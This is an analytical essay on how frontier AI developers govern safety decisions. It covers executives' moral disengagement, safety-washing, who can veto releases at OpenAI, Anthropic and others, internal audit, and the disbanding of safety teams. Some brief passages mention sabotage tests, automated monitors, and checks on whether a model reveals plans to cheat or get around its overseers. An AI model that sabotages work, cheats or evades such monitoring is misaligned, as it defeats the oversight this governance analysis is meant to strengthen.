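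Ben thought that high stakes make this worse because they increase the pressure to find a comforting story. An executive could spend time with people who think only about current models, avoid critics who might make him consider quitting, and focus on how much worse his rivals would be. Ben asked what probability Enron's roughly 25,000 employees had put on the company being fraudulent and collapsing. The newcomer doubted that so many people could reduce their fears by much, especially when the media constantly discussed extinction.

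That doubt has some merit. Executives who quote double-digit risks have not convinced themselves that AI is harmless. If they are deceiving themselves, it is more likely about their own part in the danger than about its size. The psychologist Albert Bandura spent much of his career studying how people deceive themselves about their part in causing harm.

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how ordinary, considerate people come to do harm without condemning themselves. They may tell themselves that the conduct serves a worthy purpose or compare it with something worse. They may also regard the decision as somebody else's, or overlook their own part because the work is divided into jobs that each seem harmless. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants supervised people solving problems and could punish poor performance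 with electric shocks of varying strength, which they didn't know were fake. They chose harsher punishments when the group shared responsibility than when each participant was individually responsible.

Distance from victims can also make it easier to harm them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura also discusses, people became less willing to follow orders to hurt a stranger as the victim's suffering became more visible and personal. The victims of an AI catastrophe are extremely remote, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and may never happen.

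Delegation to a safety team could encourage this kind of thinking both in the team and in those who rely on it. An engineer who makes models more capable can assume that the safety team will catch any problem. Safety researchers know that the chief executive makes the decision, and the chief executive knows that they have looked at it. Bandura adds that people in authority often arrange not to learn what they would rather not know. He cites a US secretary of state who said "Just tell me what I need to know" to a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair.

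Most of Bandura's examples are massacres, executions and arms dealing, so the comparison with an AI company is only an analogy, and nobody has run his experiment on AI executives. Bandura would expect someone avoiding guilt to say "We are more careful than our rivals", but having a motive to believe this doesn't make it false. His work gives outsiders a reason to want evidence for such claims beyond the executive's sincerity. Bandura later extended the theory from individuals to social systems, which is closer to the case of an AI company because no individual builds a frontier model alone.

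### Many hands

Bandura explains why people in a large organization may not feel responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which named the problem of many hands, the political theorist Dennis Thompson asks whether they are responsible. Like Bovens after him, he preferred to judge people individually, by what each had caused and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

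Those tests undermine several excuses an AI executive might use, including "If I don't do it, someone else will." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that if this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others too, so nobody is responsible for something they all did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else been ready to do the same thing. By that standard, each frontier developer is a cause of the danger, however many rivals it has.

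This doesn't prove that a careful company should leave the race. Amodei could accept full responsibility for taking part and still argue that his participation improves the outcome. But then he needs evidence that Anthropic reduces the danger by more than it adds through competition, and the existence of rivals isn't evidence of that.

Ignorance is another common excuse. Thompson thinks executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if they didn't foresee that particular mistake. A chief executive who sets a tight release date and later says nobody told him about a skipped test has a weak defence, even if he is telling the truth.

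Thompson's account of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows what can happen to safety rules under that kind of pressure. Engineers working for BP got their managers to approve pipes and casings that were riskier than those the company's standards required. Supervisors ignored early warnings about key equipment, and when the rig exploded, killing 11 people, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. An official commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies significant time and money.

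The credit rating agencies in the 2007 financial crisis are a closer match for an internal safety team, because their whole job was to assess risk. Analysts at the agencies had the expertise to do this, and knew that some of the securities they rated highly were almost worthless. But the investment banks pressed relentlessly for good ratings, and rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse.

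Thompson's solution is to assign responsibility in advance. An organization, or a government, names particular people to watch for flaws in how it makes decisions and to fix them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows who failed, even when the eventual disaster had many causes. He says these overseers must be both independent and knowledgeable, and admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organization best tend to be the ones who depend on it. An internal safety team is an extreme case, because its members know the company's models better than almost anyone and the company pays their salaries.

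### Safety-washing

A company can also benefit from its safety staff without listening to them. *Beware safety-washing* defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. The idea comes from greenwashing, where the standard example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saves on laundry. An AI company might focus on the most convenient kind of safety research, use "safety" to mean that a chatbot is polite and unbiased, or feature a safety team in the media but give it little power.

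The post's author expects several harms to follow. Idealistic people may take jobs at a harmful company or give it money, and the public may relax when it shouldn't. A company that already has a reputation for safety also has less reason to spend money on actual safety. Ben similarly argued in the LessWrong thread that large safety departments help glory-seeking companies look respectable and attract talent. The newcomer accepted that this might be one motive but thought it was probably not the main one, because the research was good.

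Good research doesn't refute the charge of safety-washing, just as the water hotel guests save by reusing towels doesn't refute a charge of greenwashing. A company safety-washes when it implies that its safety work achieves more than it does, so excellent researchers can take part without writing anything misleading themselves. But a company that gets good publicity from a safety paper hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

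That makes the charge hard to settle for outsiders, who see the papers and the publicity but not the meetings. Cases where safety conflicts with a commercial aim are more informative. A company can easily tolerate a safety team that takes a modest share of the computing budget, but one that delays a profitable release costs it far more. A record of delays, or of warnings that managers ignored, is therefore better evidence than the size of the team.

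### Whether safety researchers should work at the companies

Safety staff may make a dangerous company look respectable, so perhaps they shouldn't work there. Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against AI development, argues against taking safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He believes that safety methods can't catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. He also thinks safety work speeds the companies up, since techniques for inspecting and aligning a model make it easier to sell, and research into dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them.

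His other reasons concern the employer. A company under competitive pressure can reassign its researchers to work they never agreed to do, and they must obey or lose their jobs. Working long hours among well-paid colleagues at a for-profit company also makes it harder to think clearly. He also thinks that looking serious about safety helps the labs recruit, lobby politicians and market their products.

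Ellen was particularly annoyed with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that listed jobs at the labs, including some outside safety, as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin, a staff member there, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. The organization itself advised "an enormous amount of care" before joining a company that might be a huge force for harm. Ellen doubted that most people who clicked on the job listings had read that advice.

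One commenter defended working inside AI companies on the grounds that if a worried researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the safety-washing will continue slightly less effectively. The commenter also argued that organizations develop shared beliefs, so a company is more likely to end up believing that "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" if some people there keep saying it. The commenter even favoured taking jobs that advance capabilities, because managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist's worries, and staff outside the safety department may see more of what the company is building.

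This argument sounds like the excuse that Thompson rejects, since it also relies on someone else being ready to do the job. It is better than the excuse because the commenter claims that the replacement would do the job worse, and doesn't deny responsibility for taking the job. But it applies to one hire at a time. Ellen asked what would happen if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs, and in that case there might not be enough good replacements. The companies would lose scarce expertise, and the public would notice. The companies might also respond by calling ordinary product work "safety", which would let them keep the publicity even though the safety research had been lost.

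The sabotage tests illustrate the case for inside work. They came largely from a team at Anthropic, which could study the company's own models closely. The reply to the question for Duvenaud gave several reasons such tests are useful. They help researchers find the least burdensome safeguards that work, which companies will accept more easily. They encourage people to attack the safeguards and so produce frightening demonstrations that may help governments coordinate on rules. They also force a lab to think about how it uses its models and how far it trusts them. Outside researchers could do some of this, but only with access that the companies control.

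Insiders can also warn of danger. The commenter who defended inside work told Ellen that nobody had blown the whistle yet because there was no direct danger, and that people would risk their jobs when there was. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes, was a warning from insiders. Politicians could hardly dismiss its many signers as outsiders who don't understand the systems, since they build them. But the letter was safe to sign, because the signers at OpenAI and Anthropic had their companies' support and it revealed no hidden wrongdoing.

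An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026. The resignation drew attention because the researcher had worked at the company, which supports the case for joining a frontier developer. Amodei called for a slowdown after the resignation, which might support the case for leaving, although nobody has shown that the resignation caused his call.

Working at the companies therefore looks worthwhile for researchers who need access to unreleased models and would be willing to quit publicly. For research that can be done anywhere, Ellen has the stronger argument, and even the commenter who opposed him thought funding safety research elsewhere would probably be better.

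### When delegation would be an answer

Airline passengers accept that the head of the airline leaves metal fatigue to engineers because the engineers' findings can ground an aircraft and a regulator checks their work. Delegation at a frontier AI developer would deserve similar trust if the safety staff's findings could stop a model's release and a regulator checked their work.

An executive would first have to adopt the staff's argument as the company's own, by identifying the document that explains why the next model is safe enough to build and saying what the company will do if the argument fails. The king who says only "yeah, basically this" has made no promise that his subjects can hold him to. To make one, he would also have to say which of the hopefuls' precautions he will take, and that vaccinations will stop if the first patients fall ill.

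The staff would need to be free to report findings the company doesn't want. If they can publish only reassuring findings, an outsider learns very little from them. They should be able to disagree publicly with a decision and answer critics without management editing the reply. Their findings would also need to have some force inside the company. At a minimum, a named executive should have to accept each serious warning or overrule it in writing, with reasons, so that nobody could later claim ignorance and one person would be responsible for the decision instead of many.

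The safety team can't be independent of the company that employs it, so someone outside the company would have to be able to question both its researchers and its executives. Thompson would address the conflict between knowledge and independence by adding a separate body that has no other job. After the Gulf spill, the official commission suggested a citizens' advisory council alongside the expert regulators, since experts who mix with people in an industry tend to adopt its views. The outside evaluators to whom Amodei and Altman promised employee-level access in September 2026 could fill part of this role. They would have the knowledge, but their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether the company can dismiss them.

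Good safety staff can tell the chief executive how large the remaining risk is, but he must still answer for himself why he is entitled to impose it on people who never agreed to it. If he thinks a government should make that choice, he should be prepared to accept a refusal.

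## How a safety finding becomes a decision, and who can refuse a release

Suppose staff testing an unreleased model find that it could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. The leading developers' safety frameworks all cover biological weapons, so someone at the company has to respond to the finding. What happens next depends on whether the people who receive it can advise on the release, delay it or veto it.

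An adviser can warn that a model is unsafe but can't stop its release. Someone with the power to delay can hold up the work, usually until someone has investigated. Someone with a veto can refuse a release, and the chief executive can't overrule them. Companies tend to use words like "review" and "oversight" for all three, so the test is whose decision stands when the safety staff and the chief executive disagree.

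### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen would count as Critical. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

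The finding goes in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. It also considers how reliable the tests were, so a test score alone doesn't settle the matter. A Safeguards Report then describes how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk would remain. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

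OpenAI's advisory group cannot veto a release, since the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision. The chief executive can decide without the group's participation, because it has no power to "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. He also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and is responsible for funding the work. An adviser who kept objecting to releases could therefore lose the seat at the end of the year without being dismissed. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, while reappointments preserve experience.

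Giving the decision to the chief executive makes it clear who is responsible, but outsiders can judge him fairly only if they know what his advisers told him. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of it, but the public could read everything OpenAI promised to publish without learning whether Altman had overruled his advisers.

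OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a careless competitor could still lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

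### The board committee's veto

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation board can overrule the chief executive. When the committee took on its present role in 2024, The Decoder reported that it could, along with the full board, delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI also promised the full board periodic safety briefings. Under the 2025 framework, the board can reverse a decision and order a different one. The committee's power to halt a release is a full veto because the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss its members by himself.

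The committee's weakness is that it relies largely on senior managers to learn when it should use this power. They brief it on major releases, and it can demand reports from them, but its members don't run the tests. OpenAI's framework has no rule that automatically sends a case to the committee when the chief executive rejects the advisory group's recommendation. Such a rule would change very little when everyone agrees, but it would give the group the power to delay a release when the chief executive overrules it.

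### When a model really did cross the line

The hypothetical finding has a close parallel in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. By September it was sure enough to classify Astra as Critical, a level it had never assigned to a model before, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

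Read literally, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt Astra's development until it had specified a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the update was still to come when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. OpenAI had instead set new security requirements for Astra. Some training and testing that met these requirements went ahead, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused until they met them too.

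OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since the new requirements were a standard and it stopped the work that fell short of them. It also accepted delays that a company indifferent to its framework would have avoided. But a halt that lasts "until we have specified" a standard ends when OpenAI writes one, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is good enough.

The August announcement also gave some employees the power to pause work. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas in a release decision an adviser has to persuade the chief executive to stop. However, the pause applies to a particular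 run or test, and OpenAI did not specify who could restart it.

### The May 2026 framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. It covers much smaller disasters than the older framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail.

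That written justification is useful because an investigator could later compare it with what happened. But OpenAI does not define "acceptable" with an overall probability, and its risk tiers describe what a model can do rather than how much danger the company will tolerate. The tiers for loss of control are mostly still exploratory. The framework applies mainly to models that customers can use. It covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around its overseers.

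The new document also gives no one new the power to refuse a release. OpenAI refers readers to its 2025 framework for details of who decides on a release, and OpenAI (2026) called that framework the basis of its approach when it announced the new document. In the European Union, the legal provider of OpenAI's models is an Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees these risks for EU purposes. A subsidiary's directors may have legal duties of their own, but the parent company can usually replace them. Any material change to the framework goes to the Irish board and the foundation's safety committee, and OpenAI has 30 days to publish it with reasons.

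### The staged reviews of November 2026

OpenAI extended its reviews to earlier stages in the autumn. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. The company called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behavior that nobody predicted, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

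On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

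The review before internal deployment is the most valuable addition. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping the model in a sealed environment. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, and now tests the model's alignment before allowing that access. It also checks how easily people can monitor the model, such as whether it writes out its intentions when it plans to cheat. Before a public release, the company runs more tests, including outside testing for its most capable models, and re-examines the warnings its monitors raised while staff were using the model.

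Under this arrangement, the staff who found the dangerous biological ability would not have to wait for a launch date to have it formally considered. Largely the same people hold power, though. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage and that the board committee oversees the process. The word "may" allows a model to move from research into daily use without the group's review.

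Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about whether to publish it, the advisory group decides. This is the only matter on which the group has the final say, and it can only make recommendations about preventing incidents.

### Anthropic's scaling officer and the promise to pause

At Anthropic, the finding would reach the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in late 2025, staff wrote a report on the model's abilities and collected internal comments on it. The chief executive and the scaling officer then decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They shared that decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

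Anthropic's policy left open whether the officer and the chief executive must both sign, which would give the officer a veto, or whether the chief executive prevails when they disagree, which would make the officer only an adviser. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is a co-founder, so he is better placed than an ordinary employee to refuse Dario Amodei, the chief executive. He also owns a large stake in the company, which gives him a financial reason not to refuse.

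The trust has only indirect power over releases. It can replace a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but the policy gave it information about a release but no vote. Replacing directors is a sensible response to a company that has become reckless over a year, but it is far too slow to stop a model due out the following week.

Until February 2026, a finding like the one about the pathogen would also have triggered Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models beyond its thresholds without the required safeguards, and to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The revised policy dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and promises regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that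 it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is the industry's usual argument against stopping alone, and it has some force here, because a promise that executives privately expect to break is worth little. The risk reports also give outsiders more to examine than they had before. But the main value of the old promise was that it didn't depend on the company's opinion of its rivals. Amodei could now receive the biological finding, conclude that Anthropic was level with OpenAI, and continue without breaking his word. Under this system, Anthropic produced a report in August 2026 that argued at length that its own safeguards were enough and concluded that it didn't need to pause.

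### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind tests its models for what it calls Critical Capability Levels and tries to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company submits its plan for dealing with the danger to internal councils for approval, including an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. The company can release the model generally only after the appropriate body has found the safety case adequate. In September 2025, Google extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company aims, but does not promise, to tell the relevant governments if a model poses a serious danger that it hasn't dealt with.

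Council approval is formally stronger than the advice OpenAI's group gives. But the council members are Google executives and employees, and the framework gives the losing side in a dispute no independent body to appeal to.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model with Critical risk and would not release one with High risk. Senior leaders make that judgement. xAI, now part of SpaceX, assigned responsibility for particular dangers to staff it calls risk owners. Neither company gave a safety specialist a clear right to overrule its chief executive, who in both cases controls most of the shareholder votes.

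| Company | Who decides on a release | Who could refuse it against the chief executive's wishes | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | The foundation board's safety committee | The foundation's directors |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and scaling officer | The company's board; possibly the scaling officer | Trust and shareholders for the board; the company for the officer |
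| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The councils, unless Google's management overrides them | Google |
| Meta | Senior leaders | The board in theory | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes |
| SpaceX | Management under Elon Musk | The board in theory | Shareholders, with Musk holding most votes |

Almost everyone involved in these procedures is an employee the company can dismiss. Many also own its shares, so a delayed release may cost them money. Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee are in a better position to refuse a release, but they see much less of the evidence.

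### How the written commitments score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they gave the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

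Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, which covered decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score for governance was 20%, but combining the best existing practices would have given 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75% for its scaling officer, and three other companies got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

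Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so companies have a decent excuse for weak risk analysis. They have no such excuse for weak governance, because they can write down who can stop a release without a scientific breakthrough, and Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries offer established precedents.

They also found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important actions, including pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. OpenAI's promise to publish reasons for changes to its May 2026 framework addresses this lack of justification, at least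 for that document.

The percentages need some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose staff had helped write the ideal they were scoring against, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. They scored whether a commitment appeared in a public document, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that had published more commitments. The study also came out before Anthropic's February revision and OpenAI's new reviews. It is best read as evidence that the companies had bound themselves to do fairly little by the end of 2025.

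### Internal audit and the three lines

Large companies in other industries commonly divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines" model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. Managers who run the business are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance help those managers and challenge them. Internal auditors check that both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

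At a frontier developer, the managers and engineers who train and release models own the risk. Safety teams, OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's scaling officer do roughly the work of risk specialists, but the fit is imperfect because safety researchers often build the safeguards that they or their colleagues later assess. Internal auditors are mostly absent.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could add internal auditors. Auditors could examine the model, for instance by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests measure what they should. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, including safety committees, release decisions and the ways that executives override controls.

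An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, slows releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways to attack the model. An audit of governance is cheaper and stays current longer, since decision rights rarely change. OpenAI's published material leaves open whether the advisory group saw all the test results for each release, what it recommended, and what the chief executive wrote if he disagreed. A governance auditor could check the file on each release to find out.

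Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest auditing different controls at different intervals. Audits also create a security risk, because the deeper auditors look into a company's code and models, the more they could leak or have stolen from them. An outside firm is more independent than the company's own staff but increases that risk, so Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them access in tiers.

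Internal auditors couldn't stop the pathogen model, because they can only report what they find. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, they depend on the board, which approves the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal under the profession's standards. An executive therefore can't quietly replace a chief auditor who finds something embarrassing. This helps only if the board is willing to act against the chief executive, which is hard to expect at SpaceX, where Musk chairs the board. Some governments are starting to require outside audits, which are a separate check and wouldn't rely on the board in the same way.

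### What happened at banks

Nobody has measured whether giving risk officers more authority makes AI companies safer. Banks are the best available comparison, because many had chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, and some of those officers had far more authority than others.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of that authority for more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. They recorded whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, based on how badly a bank's shares did on the worst 5% of trading days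 in a year.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. These associations may arise because cautious banks appoint powerful risk officers and would have avoided trouble anyway. The economists controlled for many differences between banks but couldn't rule this out, because they couldn't assign risk officers at random.

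A study of the same crisis by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better when the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. Lehman Brothers is an example of what can happen otherwise. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, warned against taking on too much risk, and the bank moved her to a job dealing with regulators the year before it collapsed.

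These results transfer only partly to AI. Banks lose money often enough for statisticians to compare them and for risk officers to learn which warnings were right. An AI company might have no catastrophe for years and then have one so severe that no further comparison is possible. A bank's risk officer also protects the bank's shareholders from losses, so the officer and the owners want much the same thing. Someone who refuses to release a dangerous model mainly protects people outside the company and may cost its shareholders money. That suggests a safety officer needs more protection than a bank's risk officer.

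An AI company could still copy the features associated with lower losses by appointing a senior officer with high pay and direct access to the board. OpenAI's advisory group has senior members, but they serve one-year terms at the pleasure of the executive they may need to contradict.

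## What happened to safety teams and the resources promised to them

A release review can only consider problems that somebody has found, and finding them takes staff and a lot of computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised one of its safety teams a specific amount of computing power, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips and running time used for AI work.

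OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people later remembered it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. OpenAI kept adding more, and if the total had grown tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would have been only 2% of it. The schedule was vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

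Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its allocation came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

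These sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned, which left the team without anyone senior enough to win arguments over chips. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would mean that even Sutskever hadn't been able to get what OpenAI had promised.

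In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. This made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had until 2027 to deliver the promised computing power. To keep the promise, it would have had to give that computing power to whoever took over the team's work.

Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike also urged OpenAI's employees to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said they needed to keep elevating safety work. They wanted to put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building than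 on theories about how to make later ones safe.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that the best explanation for Sutskever and Leike's departures was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He reasoned that researchers who feared a catastrophe would be unlikely to leave the leading lab unless it had stopped supporting their work. He also considered whether their team had become obsolete, but argued that they could then have moved to equally prestigious jobs making models more capable.

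Salib's argument relies on OpenAI being the best place to work on the problem. But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his alignment research there, so he gave up less by leaving than Salib supposed. Sutskever had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, which was reason enough to leave. Leike's complaint about computing power is stronger evidence than the resignations, because Kahn's sources confirmed it.

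### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on the company's and the world's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

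By August 2024, OpenAI had lost many of the people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its governance staff, estimated that month that the number working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer trusted the leadership, so he was a critic and based part of his estimate on what he could learn from outside the company. But Fortune named eight of the people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

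OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and transferred all seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that February. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Promoting a mission is a very different job from Superalignment's research on how to control a model, although Gizmodo took the team for Superalignment's successor. OpenAI therefore probably lost little research when it closed the team.

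Lists of safety departures can mislead in the same way. CNN (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Whoever is right, the dispute over pornographic content had little to do with catastrophic risk.

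### Preparedness and the dispute of August 2026

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The team's leadership has changed often. OpenAI moved the first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and called himself an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson said then that OpenAI had distributed its preparedness work across several teams and placed its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, which he did for about five months.

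In July 2026 OpenAI also reorganized the rest of its safety staff. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left the same month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by August, after less than a year in the job (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*).

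In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The company described this as streamlining before its stock market listing. CTech and other outlets repeated the report without independently confirming it.

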